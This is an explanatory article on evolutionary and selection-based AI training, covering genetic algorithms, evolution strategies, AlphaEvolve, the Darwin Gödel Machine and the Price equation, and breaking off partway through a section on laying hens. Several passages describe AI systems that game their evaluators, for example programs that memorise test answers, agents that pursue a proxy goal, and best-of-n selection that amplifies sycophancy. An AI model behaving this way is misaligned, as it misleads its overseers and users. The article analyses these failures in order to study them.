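# Goal stability and proxy optimisation in evolutionary and selection-based AI training

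## What is selection-based training, and whose goal is at stake?

In selection-based training, a computer produces many versions of a program or model, a test scores each one, and the best-scoring versions become the parents of the next batch. Computer scientists have done this since the 1960s under the name genetic algorithms. In newer systems, a language model often writes the new versions. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) names three such systems: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for better programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and successful rewrites carry over to later generations.

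Each version is a *candidate*. It can be a program, a prompt, an agent or a set of model weights, which are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it behaves. The *evaluator*, which can be code, a test suite, a simulator or a judge, gives each candidate a *score*, or fitness score. Most training of large AI models instead uses gradient descent, which calculates from a model's errors how to adjust every weight slightly. Selection needs only a supply of new candidates and a way to rank them, so it can work on computer code, where there is usually nothing to adjust slightly.

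### The three conditions for evolution

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles that are enough for a population to evolve. Individuals differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (selection), and parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations (inheritance). Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism unspecified, so the principles can apply to culture as well as genes. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster.

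Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thought this wording slightly wrong, because offspring have to inherit the trait but not the reproductive success that came with it. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction. He also saw no reason to require that variation be random, since Darwinian evolution can work on changes that are already biased in a helpful direction. This matters for software, because the changes a language model proposes to a program are usually biased toward good code.

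All three conditions are easy to arrange on a computer. In the simplest arrangement, described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), the computer reproduces a candidate by copying a data structure in memory and introduces variation by randomly altering parts of the copy. Changing one candidate is called *mutation*, and combining parts of two is called *crossover*. A candidate together with its ancestors and descendants forms a *lineage*.

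Agents built on language models have more to pass on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-on sets of weights that modify a model) among the things that can persist from one version to the next. The methods they list for varying these include rewriting, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and merging (blending several models into one). Much of such an agent lies outside the model, in its *harness*: the code, prompts and tools around a language model that make it an agent. Selection can change the whole harness without changing the model's weights.

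*Selection pressure* is how strongly a higher score raises a candidate's chance of being kept or copied, and whoever runs the training can choose it. A breeder who breeds only from the best animal applies much more of it than one who keeps the better half of the herd. Traits can also spread by luck, which biologists call *drift*. For example, a parent that happens to leave many copies may pass on a feature that has no effect on the score.

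Selection can happen without inheritance. In *best-of-n*, a common technique with language models, the system generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, and no candidate produces offspring. Godfrey-Smith discusses the biological counterpart, a population in which disease kills one type faster than another and no one reproduces, and largely agrees with those who refuse to call it evolution by natural selection. But best-of-n is still selection for a single generation, and a flawed score can make it pick the wrong candidate, just as it can misdirect a thousand generations of breeding.

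### Who decides what gets copied

Horse breeders practise *artificial selection* when they choose which animals to mate, hoping for faster or smaller offspring. Lehman and colleagues describe the digital form as using a *fitness function*, a rule written by the designer that scores each candidate's performance. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance it covers before it falls over.

In *open-ended selection* there is no such rule and no target. Programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and memory, and those that copy themselves best persist. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of Tierra in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Tierra was a system of self-copying programs in which no human chose which programs survived, and it produced parasites and arms races much like those in nature. The researchers who run such a system have aims, usually to study evolution,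 but those aims play no part in deciding which programs survive.

Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, but who controls reproduction differs. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich borrow a test from animal husbandry. A population is domesticated while humans decide which animals breed, and it becomes feral when the animals regain control of breeding. House cats are at best incompletely domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated by this test, because people choose which ones to develop and release, as they did with GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that even when AI systems design their successors, humans will, at least initially, allocate the computing resources and so determine which lineages grow.

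Labels are a poor guide to which kind of selection is at work. The Darwin Gödel Machine is known for open-ended exploration, but Boudry points out that its agents are selected to produce descendants largely by their results on two sets of coding problems. Because people chose those problems, this is artificial selection. Other cases fall between natural and artificial selection. Darwin wrote of "unconscious" selection, where owners favour some animals over others and change the breed without planning to. Rana and Singh count user engagement and market performance among the pressures on AI systems. These can work in a similar way, because companies copy products that keep people clicking, whether or not anyone decided that clicks were the goal.

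Researchers disagree about how much comfort to take from human control. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about what they call evolvable AI. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that animal breeders selected for traits with no bearing on their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode control. Boudry answers that decades of selection for strength have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This is a fair reply to the idea that ability by itself brings a wish to dominate, but it answers the worry about control less well, because a chess program can only move pieces.

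Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, have a better argument that does not depend on systems going feral. They say that even fully controlled breeding can go wrong because evaluation is "phenotypic". The breeder tests how a system behaves, and no finite round of tests can rule out a rare and catastrophic failure. Boudry and Friederich also stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred dogs for viciousness. But a breeder of fighting dogs gets the trait he selected for, whereas Müller and colleagues describe a breeder who gets one he did not intend.

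### Three things people call "the goal"

Suppose a breeder wants healthy, fast horses and picks each year's parents by the result of one timed race. The question "What is the goal?" has three reasonable answers.

The *aim* is what the designer wants the system to do or be, in this case a healthy, fast horse. The score is the race time. Like nearly all scores, it is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the aim. The *pursued goal* is the outcome, if any, that the selected system itself steers towards. For a horse in mid-race, that might be reaching its stable, staying with the other horses or getting away from the whip, but it is almost certainly not a lower race time.

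CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introduction from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar three-part distinction for machine learning: the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. Only the third part differs, because it refers to the system's behaviour rather than a goal the system pursues. Such a goal is one possible explanation of the behaviour, but often the wrong one. For example, a horse may win a race because it has long legs, without wanting to reach the finish line.

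*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a bottle cap to distinguish being optimised for something from optimising for it. The cap's designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in, so the cap has been optimised for holding water, but it does not optimise for anything itself. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by some objective represented inside it. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on its internal workings, not its outward behaviour. For most purposes, it is enough to say that a system has a pursued goal if it steers towards some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way. By either standard, a high score does not prove that a candidate has a pursued goal, let alone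 that the goal is the score.

### From the aim to the score

A race tests a horse over one distance on one day. A light-boned horse may win at age three and be lame at five, and the stopwatch does not measure lameness. If such horses keep winning, the breeder will keep breeding from them, and times will improve every year while the stable fills with fragile animals. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of closing this gap between aim and score *outer alignment*.

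An *exploit* is a way of scoring high without serving the aim. Papers also call this reward hacking, objective hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and give the example of a student who copies another's homework. An exploit need not involve cunning; the light-boned horse, for example, does not know there is a rule to cheat on.

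Designers select on a proxy rather than the aim itself mostly because the aim takes too long and too much work to assess. The breeder would have to wait out each horse's whole career before choosing its successors. An evolutionary search may need to judge many thousands of candidates, too many for careful human review, so it needs a quick, automatic test. The search also has to rank candidates, and "healthy and fast" does not produce a ranking until somebody decides how much extra speed makes up for a bad knee. Early candidates are also usually very poor. A test that recognised only complete success would give them all zero, leaving no basis for choosing among them, so designers award marks for partial progress, and those marks are proxies too.

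Mathematics comes closest to an exception because it has a reliable way to check proofs, which horse breeding and most software lack. Lo and Zhao open with OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about 10,000 of its agents had produced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, showing that solutions of the equations can break down in finite time under smooth external forcing. The agents then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. With such a checker, passing the test is nearly the same as being right, and the main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement is the one the mathematicians meant.

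Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is a general warning that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Lo and Zhao reach a version of it for evolving agents. When the evaluation target is wrong, more search only brings the wrong behaviour sooner, while measured performance keeps improving. The law as usually stated does not specify a rate or a threshold. A breeder who selects horses by race times for a few years will probably get faster horses and may lose little in health, and it takes mathematics to work out when the loss begins to outweigh the gain.

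An easy precaution is to test on *held-out tasks*, which played no part in selection. The breeder could time the resulting horses over a different distance on another track. This would reveal whether a horse is fast only on the home course, but not whether it has brittle bones, because the new test still measures only speed.

### From the score to the pursued goal

Suppose the yearly race always finishes beside the stables. A horse that runs fast to get back to its stable will record an excellent time, and the breeder will breed from it. The results don't distinguish this horse from one that likes to run flat out. If the organisers then move the finish to the other end of the course, the horse that wants its stable will turn round and head back there.

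Hubinger and colleagues give a similar toy example. Designers train an agent to reach the door of a maze, and in every training maze the door is red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the door, or it may go just as competently to the red objects. *Inner alignment* is their term for closing this gap between the score and the goal the agent pursues. It matters most after training, because the score determined which candidate survived, but the candidate then acts on whatever is inside it and may no longer be scored.

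A system can have either gap without the other. The student who copies homework cares about the grade itself, so there is no gap between the score and the goal the student pursues. That is why the gap between the grade and the teacher's aim does so much damage here. A classmate who loves the subject and neglects the marked exercises to read ahead is pursuing something other than the score and is closer to what the teacher wanted, but selection on grades would keep the copier and drop the classmate.

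## How do evolutionary methods search for programs?

A genetic algorithm starts with a set of candidates, usually random. In each round, the evaluator scores every candidate, a selection rule picks parents, and crossover and mutation turn the parents into new candidates for the next round. The algorithm stops when a candidate scores well enough, scores stop rising or the budget runs out. John Holland laid the method's theoretical foundations in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. The candidates are traditionally strings of zeros and ones, where each position can stand for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to pack a particular item in a suitcase.

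### One generation by hand

Suppose the candidates are six-bit strings and the score is the number of ones. Anyone can see that 111111 is the best string, but the algorithm has only the scores of the strings it has tried. It begins with these four:

| Candidate | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 110010 | 3 | discarded |
| 011110 | 4 | becomes a parent |
| 000100 | 1 | discarded |
| 101011 | 4 | becomes a parent |

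Crossover cuts both parents after the third bit and swaps the ends, so 011|110 and 101|011 become 011011 and 101110. Both children score 4, the same as their parents. Mutation then flips the first bit of 011011 to produce 111011, which scores 5. If the two parents stay in the population with 111011 and 101110, the average score has risen from 3 to 4.25 in one generation.

Cutting after the fourth bit instead would have given 011111, which scores 5, and 101010, which scores 3. In this problem, crossover only redistributes the parents' 1s, so the two children have eight between them, as the parents do, wherever the cut falls. Crossover can bring good pieces together in one string, but if both parents have a 0 in the same position, only mutation can put a 1 there.

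The mutation was also lucky, because 011011 has two zeros and four ones, so a random flip is twice as likely to lower its score as to raise it. For 111011, a random flip is five times as likely to lower the score. As candidates get better, a growing share of random changes makes them worse, which is one reason these methods need many candidates and an evaluator that takes little compute.

### Choosing the parents

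Keeping only the top two strings discards low-scoring ones, which may contain a piece that the others lack. *Tournament selection* gives low-scoring strings a chance to become parents. It draws a few candidates at random, makes the best of them a parent, and repeats until there are enough parents. If each tournament draws two of the four strings above, with repeats allowed and ties settled at random, the two strings that score 4 each win 6 times in 16 on average. The string 110010 wins 3 times in 16, and 000100 wins once in 16, when it is drawn both times. Larger tournaments increase the selection pressure. With three draws, 000100 wins only once in 64.

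A tournament uses only the order of the scores. An older rule, roulette-wheel selection, selects each candidate with probability proportional to its score. Adding 100 points to every score would give the best string (104) and the worst (101) almost the same chance under that rule, but it would not affect a tournament.

Many genetic algorithms also use *elitism*, which means copying the best candidate, or the best few, unchanged into the next generation. Otherwise, a good candidate can be lost because random selection misses it or a mutation damages it. Elitism keeps the best score from falling, as long as the evaluator gives the same candidate the same score every time.

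Strong selection can fill the population with near-copies of an early winner, and crossover between near-copies produces almost nothing new. The search may then get stuck at a *local optimum*, a candidate that scores higher than everything one small change away but is far from the best possible. Searches over programs usually have many local optima, but the six-bit problem has none because every string except 111111 has a neighbour that scores higher.

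### Evolving program trees

Genetic programming applies the same cycle to programs, which vary in length and must follow the grammar of a programming language. John Koza, a student of Holland's, did the most to establish it, starting in the late 1980s. He represented each program as a tree. In the tree for x × x + 3, the plus sign is at the top, with the product on one branch and the 3 on the other.

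Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another. For example, swapping the 3 in x × x + 3 for the (x − 1) in (x − 1) × 2 produces two children, x × x + (x − 1) and 3 × 2, which are both valid programs. Swapping random stretches of program text would usually produce something that does not run. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. To score a program, the evaluator might run it on some inputs and measure how far its outputs are from the right answers. If the right answers followed x² + x − 1, the first child would get a perfect score.

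Evolved trees often contain code that has no effect on the program's output, such as a branch multiplied by zero. Selection does not directly remove this code because it leaves the score unchanged, but the code does affect which offspring crossover and mutation are likely to produce.

By 2010, Koza could list 77 results from genetic programming that were competitive with human work. The method's weakness is that it edits programs blindly. The number of possible changes grows very quickly with program size, and few of them help.

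### Evolution strategies on model weights

The weights of a neural network are numbers, so a mutation can nudge all of them at once. The first *evolution strategies*, which Ingo Rechenberg described in 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. The version that researchers now use on neural networks does not pick a winner. It makes n copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores all the copies. It then moves the original model by the average of the noise, weighted by the scores:

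new θ = θ + (α/n) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Zₙεₙ)

Here θ is the full list of weights, and α sets the size of the step. The random noise for the first copy is ε₁, and that copy's weights are θ + σε₁, where σ sets how much the copies differ from the original. Z₁ is the first copy's score minus the average score of all the copies, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The update therefore moves the model towards copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below average. The algorithm then throws all the copies away.

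In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune every weight of large language models with up to 8 billion weights. For years, this had seemed hopeless for models with billions of weights. They made only 30 copies of the model per step, whereas earlier work had used thousands for models with a few million weights or fewer. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

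Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two standard gradient-based methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question, then adjusts the weights to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. On a model with 3 billion weights, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best GRPO run reached 32.5%. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better of two GRPO set-ups and 17.9 for PPO. If anything, the comparison favoured the gradient methods, because their settings were tuned for each model while evolution strategies used the same settings for all of them.

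### How a model can improve when every copy is worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that this can work even when almost none of the 30 copies are better than the original. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, and at each step counted the copies that beat the original. A fair share did early in training. Partway through, that share fell to about zero and stayed there, but the model kept improving.

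A model with only two weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Let its score be x − 10y², which rises slowly as x increases and falls steeply as y moves away from zero. The original model is at (0, 0) and scores 0. Four copies at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) score −9, −9, −11 and −11, all much worse than the original. But their average is −10 and their standard deviation is 1, so their values of Z are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The weighted average of the noise is then (1, 0), the direction in which x increases and y stays the same. A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the score from 0 to 0.1. A step of the same length towards one of the best copies would raise it only to about 0.02, because it would also move y away from zero.

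Dailey and colleagues give much the same explanation for real models. In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations of a given σ all have nearly the same length, so they all lose a similar amount by leaving the ridge. The remaining differences in score depend on the direction of the perturbation. When the researchers moved the model towards the best of the 30 copies instead of averaging, it still improved, but clearly less. Smaller perturbations produced more copies that beat the original, but training was slower because noise swamped the small differences between the copies' scores.

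The averaging is still very rough. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, where the score is a linear function of the weights, the sideways part of each step is larger than the useful part by a factor of √((d − 1)/n), for d weights and n copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, this is about 15,000. Nearly all the movement in the weights is therefore random, and the method depends on most of it having little effect on the model's behaviour.

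This seems to be roughly true in practice. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains on the trained task came from a small fraction of the weight changes, the larger ones. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining changes do harm. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies made small models forget significantly more of their earlier abilities than GRPO did, which they attributed to larger weight changes. Ba and colleagues found those abilities largely intact under suitable settings, and think the earlier result came from overfitting to small training sets.

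### Larger populations and mixed results

Scoring many copies of a large model takes a lot of computation, mainly because each copy needs its own set of random numbers. A single block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs almost 17 million of them. In November 2025, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues introduced a method called EGGROLL in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. It can fill the block by drawing just two lists of 4,096 numbers and multiplying them together. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights and large populations. They also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients, using as many as 1,048,576 copies per step. It predicted text slightly better than a conventional model trained with a basic form of gradient descent (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). But the model had only six layers, and nobody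 has shown that a frontier model could be trained from scratch this way.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, for a block of this size, using fewer random numbers increases the random error of each step by only about 0.1%. EGGROLL scores every perturbation twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. Their version scores it once and compares the result with the average of the other copies, which leaves time for more perturbations. On a model with 14 billion weights, it beat EGGROLL in the same training time by 7.9 percentage points on a set of school maths problems and by 8.1 points on a harder set.

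Broader comparisons with gradient training are less one-sided than the Countdown results. Ba and colleagues trained four models on maths problems, using equal computation for evolution strategies and GRPO. GRPO produced the larger average gain in the share of questions answered correctly on one attempt. Evolution strategies did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts at each question and needed only one to be right. On the easier training set, GRPO left both the 16-attempt and 32-attempt scores lower than before training in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO appears to concentrate a model on fewer ways of answering, whereas evolution strategies preserve more of them. Evolution strategies therefore now work on language models of useful size, but which method is better depends on the task and the number of attempts allowed.

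### Language models that write the mutations

A language model can also write the candidate programs in an evolutionary search. This addresses the main weakness of genetic programming, because a model trained on a great deal of code can propose edits that usually run and often make sense. Google DeepMind introduced the approach in 2023 with FunSearch. The model writes a program, an evaluator scores it, the system keeps the best programs, and the model edits those to produce the next ones. FunSearch evolved single functions and found new mathematical constructions.

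AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, can evolve entire codebases. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop with four parts:

1. A *prompt sampler* assembles a prompt that includes programs from earlier rounds.
2. Language models propose a changed program. A fast version of Google's Gemini supplies many ideas, and a more capable version supplies fewer but better ones.
3. Evaluators run the new program and score it.
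4. A *program database* stores the program with its score, and an evolutionary algorithm decides which stored programs will go into later prompts.

In this system, a program becomes a parent by appearing in a prompt. When a prompt contains several programs, the model can combine ideas from them, so one edit can act as both crossover and mutation.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for multiplication methods using gradients, and after 15 mutations one of these programs found the new method. Google also uses a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve that recovers, on average, 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Another result made a central calculation in Gemini, which AlphaEvolve itself runs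 on, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further uses a year later, from physics to electricity grids.

These results do not show how much the evolution contributed, since a capable model might have found good programs without seeing any earlier ones. To test this, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared three similar systems on five tasks with best-of-n, in which the model wrote thousands of programs independently. Earlier comparisons had usually given both methods the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so each new program used nearly six times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as an independent one.

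When Oved and colleagues gave evolution and best-of-n the same number of tokens and removed programs that had exploited the evaluator, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of system and task. It was 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of arranging points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. On that problem, editing a good arrangement kept producing better ones, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt was almost as good. The evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison stopped and best-of-n had nearly levelled off, so longer runs might favour evolution more. Even so, in many of these searches most of the improvement seems to come from the model's knowledge and from keeping the best-scoring program, with inheritance adding a little.

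### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The language models in AlphaEvolve improve a separate program, while the candidates in the Darwin Gödel Machine are coding agents that edit their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

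The system starts with a single agent, made of a language model and two simple tools: one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. The chance of being picked rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of offspring it already has.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
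3. The new agent attempts a set of coding problems. It gets 10 at first, and promising agents get more, up to 200.
4. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Counting offspring stops the system from focusing only on the current leader, and every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being picked. The best agent's lineage included two agents that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that lineage at iteration 4.

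Over 80 iterations, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks that require changes to existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes behind these gains were the sort that a human engineer might make. For example, the agents previously had to overwrite whole files but gained a tool for replacing specific text. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

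Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the starting agent wrote all the modifications, so later agents never used their improved skills to make further improvements. Its gains soon tapered off. The other version had no archive and built each change on the latest working agent, so one bad change made the next improvement harder. Both did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. The first comparison matters most because the design assumes that an agent which solves more coding problems will also be better at modifying itself. The benchmark score is therefore a proxy for both general coding ability and the ability to self-improve. The result supports the assumption, at least for these benchmarks and over 80 iterations.

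The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves only the harness around its language model, and the model's weights never change. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the field into methods that update the model and methods that update what surrounds it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine belongs entirely to the second group. Its agents also cannot edit the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, and they do not choose the benchmark.

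### A score and nothing else

Gradient descent requires a smooth mathematical path from a model's weights to its error. A test suite that returns "passed" or "failed" does not provide one, and neither do most simulators. Selection needs only the result. Sarkar and colleagues used this to train a network built purely from 8-bit whole numbers, which is awkward for gradient methods. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes another case, in which the score depends on how the model's answer to a question fits with its separate answer about its own knowledge.

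GRPO falls in between. It also starts from a plain score for each answer, but then uses gradients to work out which weights made that answer likely. Evolution strategies update the weights directly from the scores, without calculating gradients inside the model.

The drawback of this freedom is that a score carries very little information. A score of 5 for 111011 does not identify the wrong bit, so it has to be found by trial and error. Language models partly make up for this when they write the mutations. AlphaEvolve's models take earlier programs as input, and an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine uses the logs of its own failures, so new candidates can draw on much more than a score.

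That extra information affects which candidates appear, but selection among them still depends on their scores and, in the Darwin Gödel Machine, on how many offspring they have. The strings 111011 and 011111 have different faults but are equally likely to become parents because their scores are the same. Two sorting programs that pass every test are also equally likely to become parents, even if one can sort any list and the other has only stored the answers to the tests.

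## What does selection on a score change besides the score?

When a program becomes a parent, its copies inherit all of its code, including parts that did not affect its score. Selection can therefore change traits that nobody measured. George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that gives the size of this change.

### The Price equation

The equation works for any trait that can be expressed as a number, such as a program's score, its length or its true quality:

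Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies a candidate leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The left side is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the *selection term*. The covariance is positive if candidates with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Dividing by w̄, the mean number of copies, removes the effect of the whole population growing or shrinking.

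The *transmission term*, E(w × Δz)/w̄, is the average change that happens in copying. Δz is the difference in z between a candidate and its copies. It is weighted by w, the number of copies, because a change in copying matters more when a candidate has many copies.

Suppose there are four programs:

| Program | Score | True quality | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1 |
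| C | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The mean score and the mean quality both start at 5.5. With perfect copying, the next generation contains B, C and two copies of D. The mean score rises by 1.75 to 7.25, and the mean quality falls by 0.25 to 5.25.

The Price equation gives the same answers. B and C each left one copy, which is the mean, so they add nothing to the covariance. A left one copy fewer than the mean and D left one more. A's quality is 0.5 below the mean and D's is 1.5 below, so the covariance of copies and quality is [(−1)(−0.5) + (1)(−1.5)]/4 = −0.25. The covariance of copies and score is [(−1)(−3.5) + (1)(3.5)]/4 = 1.75.

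Suppose each copy also loses 0.1 of quality, perhaps because mutations break small things the evaluator does not check. The transmission term is then −0.1, and mean quality falls by 0.35.

A designer usually sees only the scores, so they would think the programs had improved. Quality rises with score from A to B to C, so the score is a reasonable proxy for most of the programs. But D breaks the pattern, perhaps because it contains an exploit, and it leaves the most copies. If C had left two copies and D one, mean quality would have risen by 0.5.

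The trait can also be a yes-or-no property, coded as 1 or 0. Its average is then the share of candidates that have it, as *The Price equation program* (2018) explains. If D is the only program with an exploit, that share rises from 25% to 50% in one generation.

### Which traits change

When higher scores bring more copies, selection changes the average of every heritable trait that covaries with the score, whether or not the change is wanted. The averages of traits that do not covary with the score stay the same. For example, if A, B, C and D contain 12, 30, 4 and 12 lines of comments, the average is 14.5 lines both before and after selection. If D ran fast only because its computer was idle, its copies will not inherit that speed, and the transmission term will cancel the apparent gain.

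Price also wrote the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by a slope, which is the number of extra copies that go with each extra unit of the trait. A trait therefore escapes selection if the slope is zero or if every candidate has the same amount of it. In the example, the variance of quality is 1.25 and the slope is −0.2. According to Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, the slope of the best-fitting line gives the right answer however poorly the line fits, so some biologists were mistaken in thinking that the equation works only when the relationship is a straight line.

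In small populations, luck alone produces some covariance. To separate this drift from selection, Gardner uses a candidate's expected number of copies instead of its actual number.

Copying can also favour robustness to mutation, a trait that no evaluator scores. If mutations are large, most offspring of an excellent but fragile design will fail, and a mediocre design that survives most changes can overtake it. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* gives a formula for the effect. If designs have two adjustable features, and the best design has a fitness of 10 that drops away within the distance of a typical mutation, its lineage grows about 3.8-fold per generation. The lineage of a design with a fitness of 5 and ten times as much room for error grows about 4.5-fold, so it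 overtakes the first. The formula assumes random mutations, so it suits bit flips better than edits by a language model.

### The same covariance in language models

Best-of-n has no inheritance, but the selection term still applies to the answers it picks. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that best-of-n changes the average of any behaviour by

n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

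where g measures the behaviour and U is an answer's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and that these have an average rank of 0.6, while the answers that correct the user average 0.4. With n = 2, agreement rises from 50% to 60%.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting answers by score makes a model more likely to endorse a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with public *reward models*, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made the model endorse the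 mistake more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

The effect also depends on how much the model's answers vary, because a model that almost always corrects the user produces hardly any agreeing answers to select. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large a penalty on agreement would cancel the effect, but applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

### How breeders predict side effects

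Animal breeders have a simpler rule, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is the *selection differential*, the gap between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's average. It equals Price's selection term, as *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* points out. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation among individuals that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. R is the response, the gap between the offspring's average and the old population's average.

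If a herd of horses averages 60 km/h, the chosen parents average 64 km/h and heritability is 0.25, the foals should average 61 km/h. The other 3 km/h of the parents' advantage came from luck, feeding and training, which foals do not inherit. Similarly, if half the variation in software agents' scores on a noisy benchmark is luck, copies of parents that scored 10 points above average will score only about 5 points above average.

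Traits that the breeder did not select on change too. This *correlated response* is

CR = i × r × σ

where i is the selection differential of the score in standard deviations, r is the correlation between the score and the inherited part of the other trait, and σ is the standard deviation of that inherited part. Breeding from the fastest fifth of the herd makes i about 1.4. If r is −0.2 and σ is 10 units of bone strength, the foals' bones will be 2.8 units weaker on average.

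Breeders have long selected dairy cattle for milk yield, and this seems to have harmed the animals' health. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, report unfavourable genetic trends in metabolic, reproductive, claw and leg diseases. Breeders gave some weight to health, for example by scoring how easily cows calved, but these measures were poorly defined and too weak to reverse the trends. Selecting animals by their DNA may speed up such side effects along with the gains, because it can shorten the time between generations. In laying hens, it has cut that time from two years to about six months.

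The formula also applies to the trait the breeder is trying to improve. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) calls r the *accuracy* of selection in this case. If the accuracy is negative, which is possible, breeding for a trait makes that trait worse. For example, the biologist Michael Wade selected individual flour beetles to increase the size of their populations, and the next generation's populations were smaller.

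### Muir's hens

Accuracy can turn negative when animals affect one another. Laying hens kept together peck each other, sometimes to death, so the number of eggs a hen lays depends partly on her neighbours. For decades, the breeders of one commercial line selected birds by their egg output in single-bird cages, where they could not peck each other.

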